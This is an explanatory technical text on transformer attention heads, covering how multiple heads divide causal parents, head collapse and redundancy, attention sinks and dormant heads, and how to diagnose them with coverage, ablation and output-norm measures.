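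*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* gives one possible form, a construction for sequences whose lag can change from token to token. Each sequence has hidden proportions, for instance 70% lag 1 and 30% lag 2, which the model has to estimate. The transformer labels each value it passes on with the distance, so the first layer can store evidence by lag instead of by the candidate's position. All the evidence for lag 1 goes into slot 1, whichever token it comes from, so evidence for different lags stays separate when the second layer averages.

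One head per layer is then enough. The second layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens after the first few, and the third layer uses the same formula as before. The paper shows that this formula is one step of mirror descent, starting from equal proportions for all lags. Mirror descent is a standard method for improving a set of proportions.

The correct second-layer row in that design is therefore almost flat, whereas the correct row in the earlier construction has stripes. A researcher could easily dismiss a near-uniform head in the middle of such a model, even though it does all the gathering. The 2025 models had no built-in distance labels. Some may have learned position vectors that serve the same purpose, but this is conjecture, and the labelled design doesn't explain how their second layers work.

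## When several heads choose the same parent

A single head can find a token's parent when there is only one. But when tokens have two or three parents, a reader has to judge the heads of a layer together, because every map may correctly show one parent while none of them shows another.

### What a healthy set of maps looks like

Nichani and colleagues extended their fixed-graph task so that every non-root token has $k$ parents. The transition table has a row for each combination of parent symbols, so two parents and 10 symbols give 100 rows. The target also has $k$ parents among the earlier tokens, instead of always depending on the last one.

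Their written solution puts $k$ heads in the first layer. Head 1 attends to the earliest parent of each token, head 2 to the next, and so on, and each head copies its parent's symbol into a separate block of the residual stream. The last row is an exception because the last token makes the prediction, so in that row the heads attend to the parents of the target. A scoring script has to allow for this.

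The second layer compares the symbols copied to the last position with those copied to every other position, block by block. Each match adds $\beta_2$ to the score. With a large $\beta_2$, the last token attends only to tokens whose parents all match its own, including itself. Attending to itself adds one false count, which matters less as the sequence grows.

A five-token graph that Cheng and colleagues use as an illustration shows the ideal division of labour. Tokens 1 and 2 are roots. (This graph has no target, so its last row needs no exception.)

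| Attending token | Parents | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |

Head 2 always attends to the previous token here, so a fixed lag of 1 would explain its map equally well. No fixed lag explains head 1's map, because its lags are 2, 3 and 3.

The heads must also divide the parents the same way in every row. If they swapped parents only in row 4, every parent would still receive attention, but the second layer would compare the first parent of one token with the second parent of another. The counts would be wrong unless the transition table treats both parents alike. If the heads swapped parents in every row, the counts would still be correct, because the numbering of the heads is arbitrary.

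Nichani and colleagues trained models on three graphs. In the first, each token's parents are the two tokens before it. In the second, token $i$ depends on the previous token and the token at position $(i-1)/2$, rounded down. In the third, each token's parents are the three tokens before it. The models had as many heads per layer as each token had parents, and each first-layer head learned one parent per token, as in the written solution. The single-parent models had started from zero weights, but these models started from small random weights, which the researchers say was "necessary to break the symmetry between the heads".

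### How a shared objective produces duplicates

Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with a different training objective. They trained one attention layer with two heads on a graph of 10 tokens, eight of which have two parents each. Instead of predicting tokens, the model maximised

$$L = \frac{1}{KT} \sum_{h=1}^{K} \sum_{i,j} I(i;j)\, A^{h}_{ij},$$

where $K$ is the number of heads, $A^h$ is the map of head $h$ and $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between tokens $i$ and $j$. With a single head, this objective suits a graph in which every token has one parent. With two heads, both learned the same map and missed the other parents. The result was the same for ordinary and chi-squared mutual information.

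In the formula, the weights in a row sum to 1, so each head contributes a weighted average of the mutual informations in that row. The average is highest when all the weight is on the most informative token, which is the same for every head because $I(i;j)$ doesn't depend on $h$.

Suppose a token's two parents have mutual information of 0.30 and 0.20 with it. The average over two heads is 0.30 if both attend to the first parent, and 0.25 if each attends to a different one. Head collapse therefore maximizes the objective $L$. Different starting weights can't prevent it, because a head that begins on the second parent still raises $L$ by moving its weight to the first.

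Making the second head attend to the second most informative token wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because a token that merely resembles the first parent can be more informative than the second parent, as an earlier example showed.

### Why next-token training can divide the parents

The models of Nichani and colleagues avoided collapse because the next-token loss depends on the combined set of symbols the heads copy. A second copy of the same symbol adds no information. Given enough examples in the sequence, the best achievable loss falls by the mutual information between the child and all the copied symbols together. In the example, two copies of the first parent reduce the loss by 0.30, while copying both parents reduces it by at least 0.50 if the parents are independent. Next-token training therefore favours having the heads copy different parents, which the shared objective penalises.

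Collapse in the two-layer solution would visibly harm the model's predictions. Both blocks would hold the same parent's symbol, so the second layer would select every token that matches on that parent alone, and the model would predict as if the other parent had no influence.

Training may not find a better solution even if one exists. If two heads have identical weights and the later layers treat them alike, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed this problem in a simpler model. Each sequence contains one informative token among noise, and the model averages the outputs of its heads. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part that flips sign at random from sequence to sequence.

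Both heads first learned the constant part together. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, that took about one unit of training time, and the heads began to differ only after about ten units. The paper proves that heads can't separate by themselves in the idealised limit of smooth training, so the difference has to come from the starting weights or from the randomness of training on small batches. Heads that never specialise can also add harmful noise to the average in this model, because softmax forces them to attend somewhere.

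The same delay appears in the training run described earlier, where two heads both attended to lag 1 during a plateau before one moved to lag 2. Varre and colleagues say their analysis of such plateaus also covers graphs with gaps, such as parents at lags 2 and 4. They add that one earlier theoretical study avoided the plateau by starting each head on a different token. Edelman and colleagues also found that learning happened in stages when they trained attention-only models with three heads per layer on chains with two parents per token. The models first used symbol frequencies, then one parent, then both. Their single-head models never did better than a one-parent prediction.

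### Kernel-guided mutual information

Cheng and colleagues prevent collapse by giving each head its own score. Let $\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that a child has symbol $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent has symbol $s$, averaged over the other parents. They call this the marginal transition kernel of parent $\ell$. For head $\ell$, the kernel-guided mutual information between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

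$$\tilde I^{\ell}(i;j) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{s,s'} P_j(s)\,\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)\, \log \frac{P_{ij}(s',s)}{P_i(s')\,P_j(s)}\right].$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the symbol frequencies of the two tokens, and $P_{ij}$ is their joint distribution. Ordinary mutual information weights each logarithm by the actual joint probability $P_{ij}$, while the new score weights it by the joint probability the two tokens would have if $j$ were the $\ell$-th parent of $i$.

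This is the version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are the same. All tokens have the same symbol frequencies in this setting, so the score can be rearranged as

$$\tilde I^{\ell}(i;j) = I\big(i;\, p_\ell(i)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_j\,\pi^\ell \,\big\|\, P_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $p_\ell(i)$ is the $\ell$-th parent. Every candidate starts with the mutual information of the true parent and loses points if its relationship to the child differs from that parent's. A very informative token can therefore score badly.

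The earlier example with a misleading token shows the effect. The child usually copies $a$ and sometimes $b$, while $c$ only resembles $a$. Head 1 uses the kernel of $a$, which agrees with the child 90% of the time, and head 2 uses the kernel of $b$, which agrees 60% of the time.

| Earlier token | Ordinary mutual information | Score for head 1 | Score for head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (parent) | 0.53 | **0.53** | -0.42 |
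| $c$ (not a parent) | 0.32 | 0.49 | -0.16 |
| $b$ (parent) | 0.03 | 0.20 | **0.03** |

Head 2 now chooses $b$, the least informative of the three tokens, because $a$ and $c$ agree with the child too often to fit its kernel.

For the KL version, Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient ascent from zero scores brings head $\ell$'s weight on every token's $\ell$-th parent as close to 1 as desired. Their bound on the number of steps grows roughly as $T^2 \log T$ with sequence length $T$ and is inversely proportional to the information gap, the smallest difference in score between any head's best and second-best candidates. The estimated scores have to be accurate to within a quarter of that gap. In the table, head 1's score for $a$ is only 0.04 higher than its score for $c$, so the estimates would need to be accurate to within 0.01.

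The guarantee of finding the right parents doesn't extend to other divergences. When each token has one parent, the chi-squared version equals the gradient signal $g_{ij}$ from the single-parent proof. In the example above, however, its scores for head 2 are 0.16 for $a$, 0.13 for $c$ and 0.04 for $b$, so both heads would choose $a$ again. Although it lacks the guarantee, the chi-squared version can have the larger gap, and it trained faster than the KL version in a test with 100 tokens.

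### What the experiment tested

Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on the 10-token graph, with three symbols and one fixed transition table. In both cases, the two heads' maps together matched the graph's 16 arrows. The KL run used exact scores calculated from the generating process, so it tested whether training can find the parents once the scores are known. The chi-squared run was a harder test because it used estimated scores.

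They also compared the KL method with five established algorithms on five datasets of 10,000 samples. The graph was small, and the KL method recovered all of it every time, in 0.057 seconds. Two of the established algorithms, hill climbing and A* search, also made no errors but took about 1.1 seconds.

The method has three main limitations. First, it requires the parents' kernels to differ. If a child is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, both kernels are 50/50 and neither head gets any signal. If two parents have the same nonzero influence, both heads get the same scores and the parents tie. If the heads start from zero, each would then divide its weight equally between the two parents.

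Second, someone has to estimate the score for every pair of tokens and every head before training. Cheng and colleagues give a procedure for the chi-squared version, but it requires many long sequences and further conditions on the graph and the transitions.

Third, the proof doesn't explain how heads come to differ under next-token training. Its model has a single layer, its attention depends only on position, and it makes no predictions. The sequences affect training only through the estimated scores.

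### One head can carry several parents

A transformer also does not always need a separate head for each parent. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Ekbote and colleagues prove that, for any $k$, two layers with one head each can represent the counting method for a chain in which every token depends on the previous $k$ tokens.

The first-layer head uses the unequal weights described earlier, because equal weights would give A, A, B and B, A, A the same average. With three parents, the symbol three places back always has more than half of the total weight. A network that processes each position separately between the two attention layers can therefore identify that symbol with a simple threshold.

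The model needs this symbol to build a second summary. The head's average summarizes the three tokens before position $n$, but to predict the next token, the model also needs a summary of the three tokens ending at $n$. It gets one by removing the oldest symbol from the average, adding the current symbol and rescaling. The second layer then compares the last position's new summary with the old summaries at all positions, and attends to the positions where they match.

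For third-order chains with 5 symbols and 100 tokens, the paper's formulas give about 13,000 parameters for this construction, compared with 220,000 for Nichani and colleagues' solution with one head per parent. But the construction needs higher numerical precision as $k$ grows. The failure of Edelman and colleagues' single-head models doesn't contradict the theorem, because those models had no network between the attention layers.

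The proof that training finds such a solution covers only $k=1$. For $k=3$, the evidence is the trained model described earlier, whose first-layer map resembled the construction.

Ekbote and colleagues also describe a version that uses a second first-layer head instead of the extra computation by the network. The two heads have the same pattern of weights, shifted by one position. For $k=3$, they share two of their three tokens, but the second layer needs both heads, so heads can look alike without being redundant.

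### Telling collapse from useful redundancy

The first check is how similar the heads' maps are, which is best measured row by row with the overlap score defined earlier. Cheng and colleagues trained two heads on a second graph of 10 tokens, three of which had only one parent. For two of those three, both heads attended to the parent. For the third, one head found the parent and the other spread its weight over irrelevant tokens. The heads missed no parent in either case, so duplicate rows are a problem only when the token has another parent that no head attends to.

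The second check is coverage. For each parent of each non-root token, take the largest weight that any head in the layer gives it, then average:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(j \to i) \in E} \max_h A^h_{ij},$$

where $E$ is the set of arrows in the graph. Suppose two heads each put 0.9 on their chosen parent and 0.05 on the other. If they divide the parents, coverage is 0.9. If they both choose the same parent, it is 0.475. A single head that reads $k$ parents can't score above $1/k$, so a low value is a fault only if the model should have one head per parent.

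The third check is to remove the heads one at a time and together. The table below shows how much the loss should rise in three ideal cases, if the rest of the model makes the best use of what remains. The first two cases have the independent parents from before, with mutual informations of 0.30 and 0.20. In the third case, the token has only the first parent.

| Case | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Remove both | Parents covered |
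|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads divide two parents | at least 0.30 | at least 0.20 | at least 0.50 | 2 of 2 |
| Both heads on the first of two parents | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 of 2 |
| Both heads on the only parent | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 of 1 |

Removing heads separates divided heads from duplicated ones, but it gives the same result for harmful collapse and harmless duplication. Only coverage distinguishes those two cases, and measuring it requires the true graph. We can confirm the diagnosis by comparing the intact model's loss with that of a predictor that counts matches in all the parents. A collapsed model should have the higher loss.

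Researchers studied redundant heads in language models well before these synthetic tests. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that they could remove many heads from Google's language model BERT with little loss of performance. Clear maps were a poor guide to which heads mattered, because some heads with readable patterns were dispensable and some with complex patterns were critical. Kadem and Zheng also describe a pruning procedure that retested the remaining heads after each removal, in case they had been compensating for one another.

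Such compensation may be more common in larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. The effect was about 30 times as large in a model with 14 million parameters as in one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and the paper suggests that their functions may overlap. Redundancy also varies with depth. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads differed more from one another in the middle layers than in early or late layers, so it is best to compare a head's similarity score with those of other heads in the same layer.

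*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed induction heads in groups by replacing their outputs with their averages. In each model it removed the five strongest, then the rest of a larger community of connected heads, and then the whole community. In four models the five heads mattered on their own, but the separate effects of removing them and removing the rest added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community, so the two groups' functions overlapped. In GPT-2-large, removing the five heads had an effect of only 3.6%, compared with 108.5% for the whole community.

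However, that community contained 184 of the model's 720 heads, and removing it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing random groups of heads for comparison had effects of 20% to 24%. Some of the damage from removing many heads at once therefore comes from the number removed, regardless of what those heads do.

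## Heads that attend to the first token or do nothing

Duplicated heads read from relevant tokens, but many heads in trained language models use the first token as an attention sink. Some of these sink heads are dormant, meaning they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Sink heads' maps show a bright first column and little else, and you can't tell from that column alone which heads are dormant.

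### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Because the attention weights in a row sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to read can't set them all to zero. It can spread them evenly, which adds an average of unrelated tokens to the residual stream, or it can concentrate them on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose that a head at position 10 gives the first token a score of 5 and the other nine tokens, including token 10 itself, a score of 0. Since $e^5 = 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first token's weight is

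$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + 9} = 0.94.$$

The nine ordinary tokens share the remaining 0.057 equally. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output is 0.057 times the average of the nine ordinary value vectors, or about 6% of what it would be if the head attended evenly to those nine tokens alone.

The same score gives the first token less weight in a longer sequence. With 999 ordinary tokens, a score of 5 gives it only 13% of the weight, and the head would need a score of about 9.7 to get back to 94%.

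Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this effect as a gate. If the first token's value is zero, the output at position $i$ is

$$r_i = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}\, v_j.$$

The sum is the output the head would have without the first token, and the factor $1 - A_{i1}$ scales it down. In the example, this factor is 0.057.

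A head that uses a sink to suppress its output must also give the sink a small value. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on its size. If the sink $s$ gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

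If $\epsilon = 0.057$, the output has norm at most 0.06, and the other value vectors have norm at most 1, then the sink's value vector has norm at most about 0.12.

The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector can't depend on the rest of the input. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put almost every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, over 98% of the items developed a few enormous values in their hidden vectors, which rarely happened when the same items came later. The model rescales each vector before computing attention, which makes these vectors nearly identical. A head can then learn one query direction that matches the first token in any text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop the same enormous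 values, so they can become sinks too.

### Active on one input, dormant on another

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, showed how a single head can switch between being active and doing nothing. They trained a one-layer transformer with one head on sequences of characters from an alphabet of 64, each beginning with a start token. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "at" is always followed by "a".

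The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the smallest value vector. The head therefore attended to an earlier character only when the next character had a causal parent before the current position. The position-wise network after the attention layer handled the ordinary transitions, which depend only on the current position.

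According to their analysis of training, the heavy attention weight on the start token and its small value vector appear together because each reinforces the other. This continues until all the ordinary tokens give the start token nearly the same score. They saw the same development in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model.

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from 0) was active on code from GitHub and dormant on text from Wikipedia. A researcher who tested it only on Wikipedia would have labelled it useless. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Gemma 7B, studied by Barbero and colleagues, that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, so it can be active in one row of a map and dormant in the next.

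The layer at which sinks appear can also vary with the input. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, define a sink's start as the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, excluding the first 16 rows from the average. In Qwen3, sinks started at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40.

Yang and Song also found that about two to three layers before the sink, the hidden vectors' variation became distributed differently across directions. When they edited this distribution after a layer had computed attention, the edits changed sinks in later layers more than random edits of the same size did, weakening them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthening them in GPT-OSS. Sink strength shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06. How well the early change predicted a sink varied between sets of prompts.

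### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo proves that, for one kind of task, sinks are not an accident of training that a better optimizer would avoid. Each sequence contains a start token, one trigger at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. If the trigger is token 4, the correct outputs at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0 and $(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/3$.

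The theorem for one-layer softmax models concerns the worst error over all inputs. As that error approaches zero, the attention weight on the start token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position, except on a vanishing fraction of inputs.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a nearly perfect model keeps a fixed amount of attention weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position. Its output there must still be almost zero, so the value matrix has to map those tokens to almost nothing. But then the model can't output the correct average at the trigger. Two tokens with different content would both have values near zero, so replacing one with the other would barely change the output, although the correct average would change by a fixed amount.

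For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position.

Ran-Milo then replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of ordinary tokens so far. These weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can output exactly zero by giving every token a negative score. A one-layer ReLU model can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. In experiments, one-layer and two-layer softmax models developed strong sinks, while the ReLU models had none. Guo and colleagues had already found that ReLU attention removed the sink in their character task.

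The theorem covers only this averaging task. Ran-Milo expects nearly the same argument to work for similar tasks, such as retrieving one marked token and ignoring the rest, but leaves open exactly which tasks require a sink. Language models don't have an explicit target of zero for any head, so the proof makes this explanation of their sinks plausible but doesn't show that every sink has this purpose. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* by Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) adds some evidence that sinks depend on the task. In models of about a million parameters, changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

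The same pressure might explain why, in the graph experiments of Nichani and colleagues, root tokens in a standard transformer attended to the first token instead of evenly to all tokens. This remains a guess because nobody has reported the value vectors in that model.

### Head size and the circuit in GPT-2

Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models from scratch, changing one setting at a time, to find which design choices strengthen sinks. The standard version had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They measured the sink ratio, which is based on how many heads put more than a set share of their attention weight on the first token.

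The length of the query and key vectors had the largest effect of the head settings they tried:

| Head dimension | Sink ratio | Sink ratio with total size held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% |

In the middle column, every model has 32 heads, so models with smaller heads also have less total attention capacity and predict text less well. In the last column, models with smaller heads have more of them, up to 512 heads of dimension 8, which removes that difference in capacity. The trend remains but is weaker. Sun and colleagues argue that a larger space makes it easier to separate the first token's key from the others, which a head needs to do to produce a large gap in scores.

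Better-trained models generally had more sinks, so a high sink ratio doesn't indicate that training went wrong. Doubling the training text raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%, while most of the badly chosen learning rates lowered it.

Researchers had often linked sinks to the very large numbers in the first token's hidden vector. Sun and colleagues separated the two by changing how the model rescales its vectors. Adding a rescaling step after each block cut the largest number from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio (44.7%). Another method cut the largest number to 153, while the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. The large numbers are one way to produce a sink, but sinks can also form without them.

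GPT-2 has a particular circuit for it, which Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out in the 124-million-parameter version. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query. Before scaling, the score therefore splits into two parts:

$$(W_Q x_i + b) \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The second part raises or lowers token $j$'s score by the same amount for every attending token $i$. It is unusually large for the first position. GPT-2 marks each position with a learned vector, and the first layer's position-wise network turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large coordinates. In later layers, the query bias and the key matrix respond most strongly to those coordinates.

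To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the average attention weight on position 1. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. The average included only the second half of each text and left out the first few layers and the last one.

| Change | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
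| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap only their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own identity | 0.561 |
| Skip all position-wise networks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Erase the three key-matrix columns for the large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Erase three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

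Uniform attention would give 0.034 on this measure, so the sink at position 1 is completely gone in the third and fourth rows. Erasing the token's identity has no effect, which confirms that position alone creates the sink. The query bias can't be the only cause, because nearly half of the attention weight remains without it.

GPT-2's sink circuit doesn't generalize, because many other models develop sinks without a query bias, and some without learned position vectors. A method that removes GPT-2's sink by editing one of these parts may therefore have no effect in another model.

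### What a sink can pass on

The sinks described so far hold unwanted attention weight. Fesser and colleagues call this a no-operation and contrast it with a broadcast, which produces the same bright column in the attention map. In a broadcast, the sink has an ordinary value vector, and many tokens attend to it to receive the same information.

Small models were trained on two tasks. In the first, a head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and reproduce all other tokens. It learned an attention sink with a value vector close to zero. In the second, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. Most of the attention in its first layer went to the selected token, whose value vector was as long as those of the other tokens, about 5.5. Because every position received nearly the same vector, the layer's output was close to rank one, with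 rows that were nearly multiples of a single vector.

These two signs, the length of the sink's value vector and the rank of the output, were then used to test pretrained vision transformers. In the large model DINOv2-G, the sinks fell into two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and outputs of rank close to one.

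Interventions supported the distinction between no-operation and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-operation sink's value to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, disrupted the model's representations. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution was also disruptive. Replacing its value with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's.

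Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink there can gather information from the whole image before passing it on. The first token of a language model can't do this because it can attend only to itself. It could still broadcast the same vector for every input, which would act as a bias. A full stop later in the text can attend to the tokens before it, so a sink there might carry information about them.

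Two studies suggest that the constant added by attending to the sink matters. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for video, sound and text. The sink's value vectors had small norms but a few clearly larger coordinates, and the researchers interpret these vectors as a shared bias. Rotating the outputs of other positions towards the sink's value improved accuracy slightly (from 80.1% to 80.8% on one test), and those positions then attended less to the sink. This drop would be expected if attention to the sink had been supplying the bias.

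In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the entire prompt at one layer during prompt processing, so that it had information to pass on. Average accuracy in four vision-language models rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The sink also became weaker, and later layers attended more to the prompt. The gains are not much larger than the reported variation of about one point, but they show that at least some heads use what they read from the first token.

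### Removing the heads

If a head with a strong sink does nothing, removing it should cost nothing. Researchers have tested this in several models, with results that look contradictory:

| Source | What they removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | over 12% of heads on average, chosen anew for each input | accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original |
| Sok and colleagues | 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B, strongest sinks first | average accuracy from 0.648 to 0.641 |
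| Sok and colleagues | 25% of Llama-3.1-8B, strongest sinks first | average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.631 |
| Yoo and colleagues | one head with a sink score of 0.755 | accuracy changes total +1.36 points |
| Yoo and colleagues | one head with a sink score of 0.776 | accuracy changes total −3.91 points |

In these studies, a head's sink score is its average attention weight on the sink. Sok and colleagues first removed heads one at a time. Removing a high-scoring head hardly affected accuracy, while removing some low-scoring heads affected it more. They then removed the highest-scoring heads together. On eight multiple-choice tests, this preserved accuracy better than two standard pruning methods, which choose what to remove by the size of weights and activations.

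Their Llama result shows the limits of the rule. At 25% removal, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. With one standard pruning method it rose only to 10.75, although accuracy on the tests was lower. So heads that seem dispensable on multiple-choice questions may still help predict text. In the early layers of this model, Sok and colleagues also found fairly high sink scores on heads whose removal sometimes reduced accuracy.

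Yoo and colleagues removed single heads from the multimodal model and found no consistent trend. The heads in the last two rows of the table have almost the same score, but removing them had opposite effects. Each total adds the changes on two halves of a benchmark, so the average change per half is half as large. The table in their paper also shows a few selected heads, and some of the smaller gains may be noise. Still, removing one head caused a combined loss of 3.91 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all such heads are idle.

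A sink score can't show whether a head does nothing, because it measures only how much attention weight the head puts on the first token. Two heads that each put 0.76 on the first token have 0.24 left for other tokens. If the value vectors of those other tokens are ten times as long in one head as in the other, that head's output can be ten times as large. The heads may also differ in the first token's value vector and in how later layers use their output.

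Removing a head also has a very different effect from removing the sink. In the ten-token example, deleting the head removes an output that was only 6% of the ordinary average. Hiding the first token from the head would spread all the weight over the other nine, and the output would become about 17 times as large. Rizwan and colleagues describe a case from Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink. When a model processing a long stream of text could no longer attend to its first few tokens, its perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four of those tokens in memory returned the perplexity to its earlier level.

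Yoo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they set the single largest coordinate of the sink's key vectors to zero. This nearly eliminated the sink, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one test and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another.

### Diagnosing a dormant head

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways to find inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The 12 consist of six measures, each used both raw and divided by its layer average. Two measures use attention weights (first-token weight and entropy), two use the lengths of value vectors, and two use the length of the head's output. The measures selected noticeably different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets chosen by any two measures overlapped by at most 58%.

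The researchers then set the selected heads' outputs to zero and tested accuracy. The best measure overall was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. It came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. A rule based only on the first token's weight would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. Dividing by the layer's average matters because typical lengths differ between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value length of 1 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

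Four hypothetical heads show why a diagnosis needs several measurements. Each takes the ten tokens from the first example as input, and head output vectors in the layer have an average length of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, all value vectors within a head point in the same direction.

| Head | Weight on first token | Length of its value | Length of other values | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
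| P | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S | 0.76 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.98 |

P, Q and S look dormant by sink weight alone, while R looks active. But if a head counts as dormant when its output is below 10% of the layer's average, the dormant heads are P and R. Q passes on the first token's value, possibly as a shared bias. S has a strong sink but still makes a normal contribution from its remaining weight. If the value vectors pointed in different directions, they could partly cancel, so the output has to be measured rather than calculated from their lengths.

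For a real head, the diagnosis has five steps:

1. Average the weight on the first token, leaving out early rows. In a ten-token sequence, a uniform head scores 0.29 over all rows but only 0.13 over the last five, because early rows have few other tokens to attend to.
2. Compare the length of the first token's value vector with the typical length for other tokens in the same head.
3. Measure the length of the head's output in each row and divide the average by that of the layer. It is best to do this after the output matrix, which determines what reaches the residual stream. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before that matrix, so their threshold doesn't carry over directly.
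4. Repeat the measurements on different kinds of input, such as prose, code and mathematics, and look at single rows as well as averages.
5. Remove the head on each kind of input and check whether the model's predictions change.

A head that passes every test for dormancy on one kind of text should get the label "dormant on this text". When the graph is known, the first step needs extra care because the first token may be a true parent, and a large weight on it would then be correct.

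### Architectural and training remedies

Since softmax creates the need for a sink, one remedy is to build a sink into the formula. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a learned number $b$ in the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}.$$

The extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the head's output. With $b = 5$ and only the nine ordinary tokens from the example, the visible weights add up to 0.057 instead of 1. A reader who uses row sums to check a map's orientation has to add the missing share first.

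The other common remedy is gated attention, which the Qwen3-Next model uses. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the attending position. A value near 0 suppresses the head's output, so the head doesn't need a sink. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters, according to Rizwan and colleagues. When all heads shared one gate value, average attention to the first token was 30.1%.

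In Sun and colleagues' experiments, gates removed strong attention sinks only if they depended on the current hidden vector. Gates that were constant, or that depended only on the token's identity or position, left strong sinks in place. This fits the idea that a head needs to switch off for some inputs but not others.

Gating makes attention maps cleaner but easier to misread. A gated head can attend sharply to the correct parent while its gate is almost closed, so almost nothing reaches the residual stream. A researcher has to save the gate values along with the attention weights to find these dormant heads.

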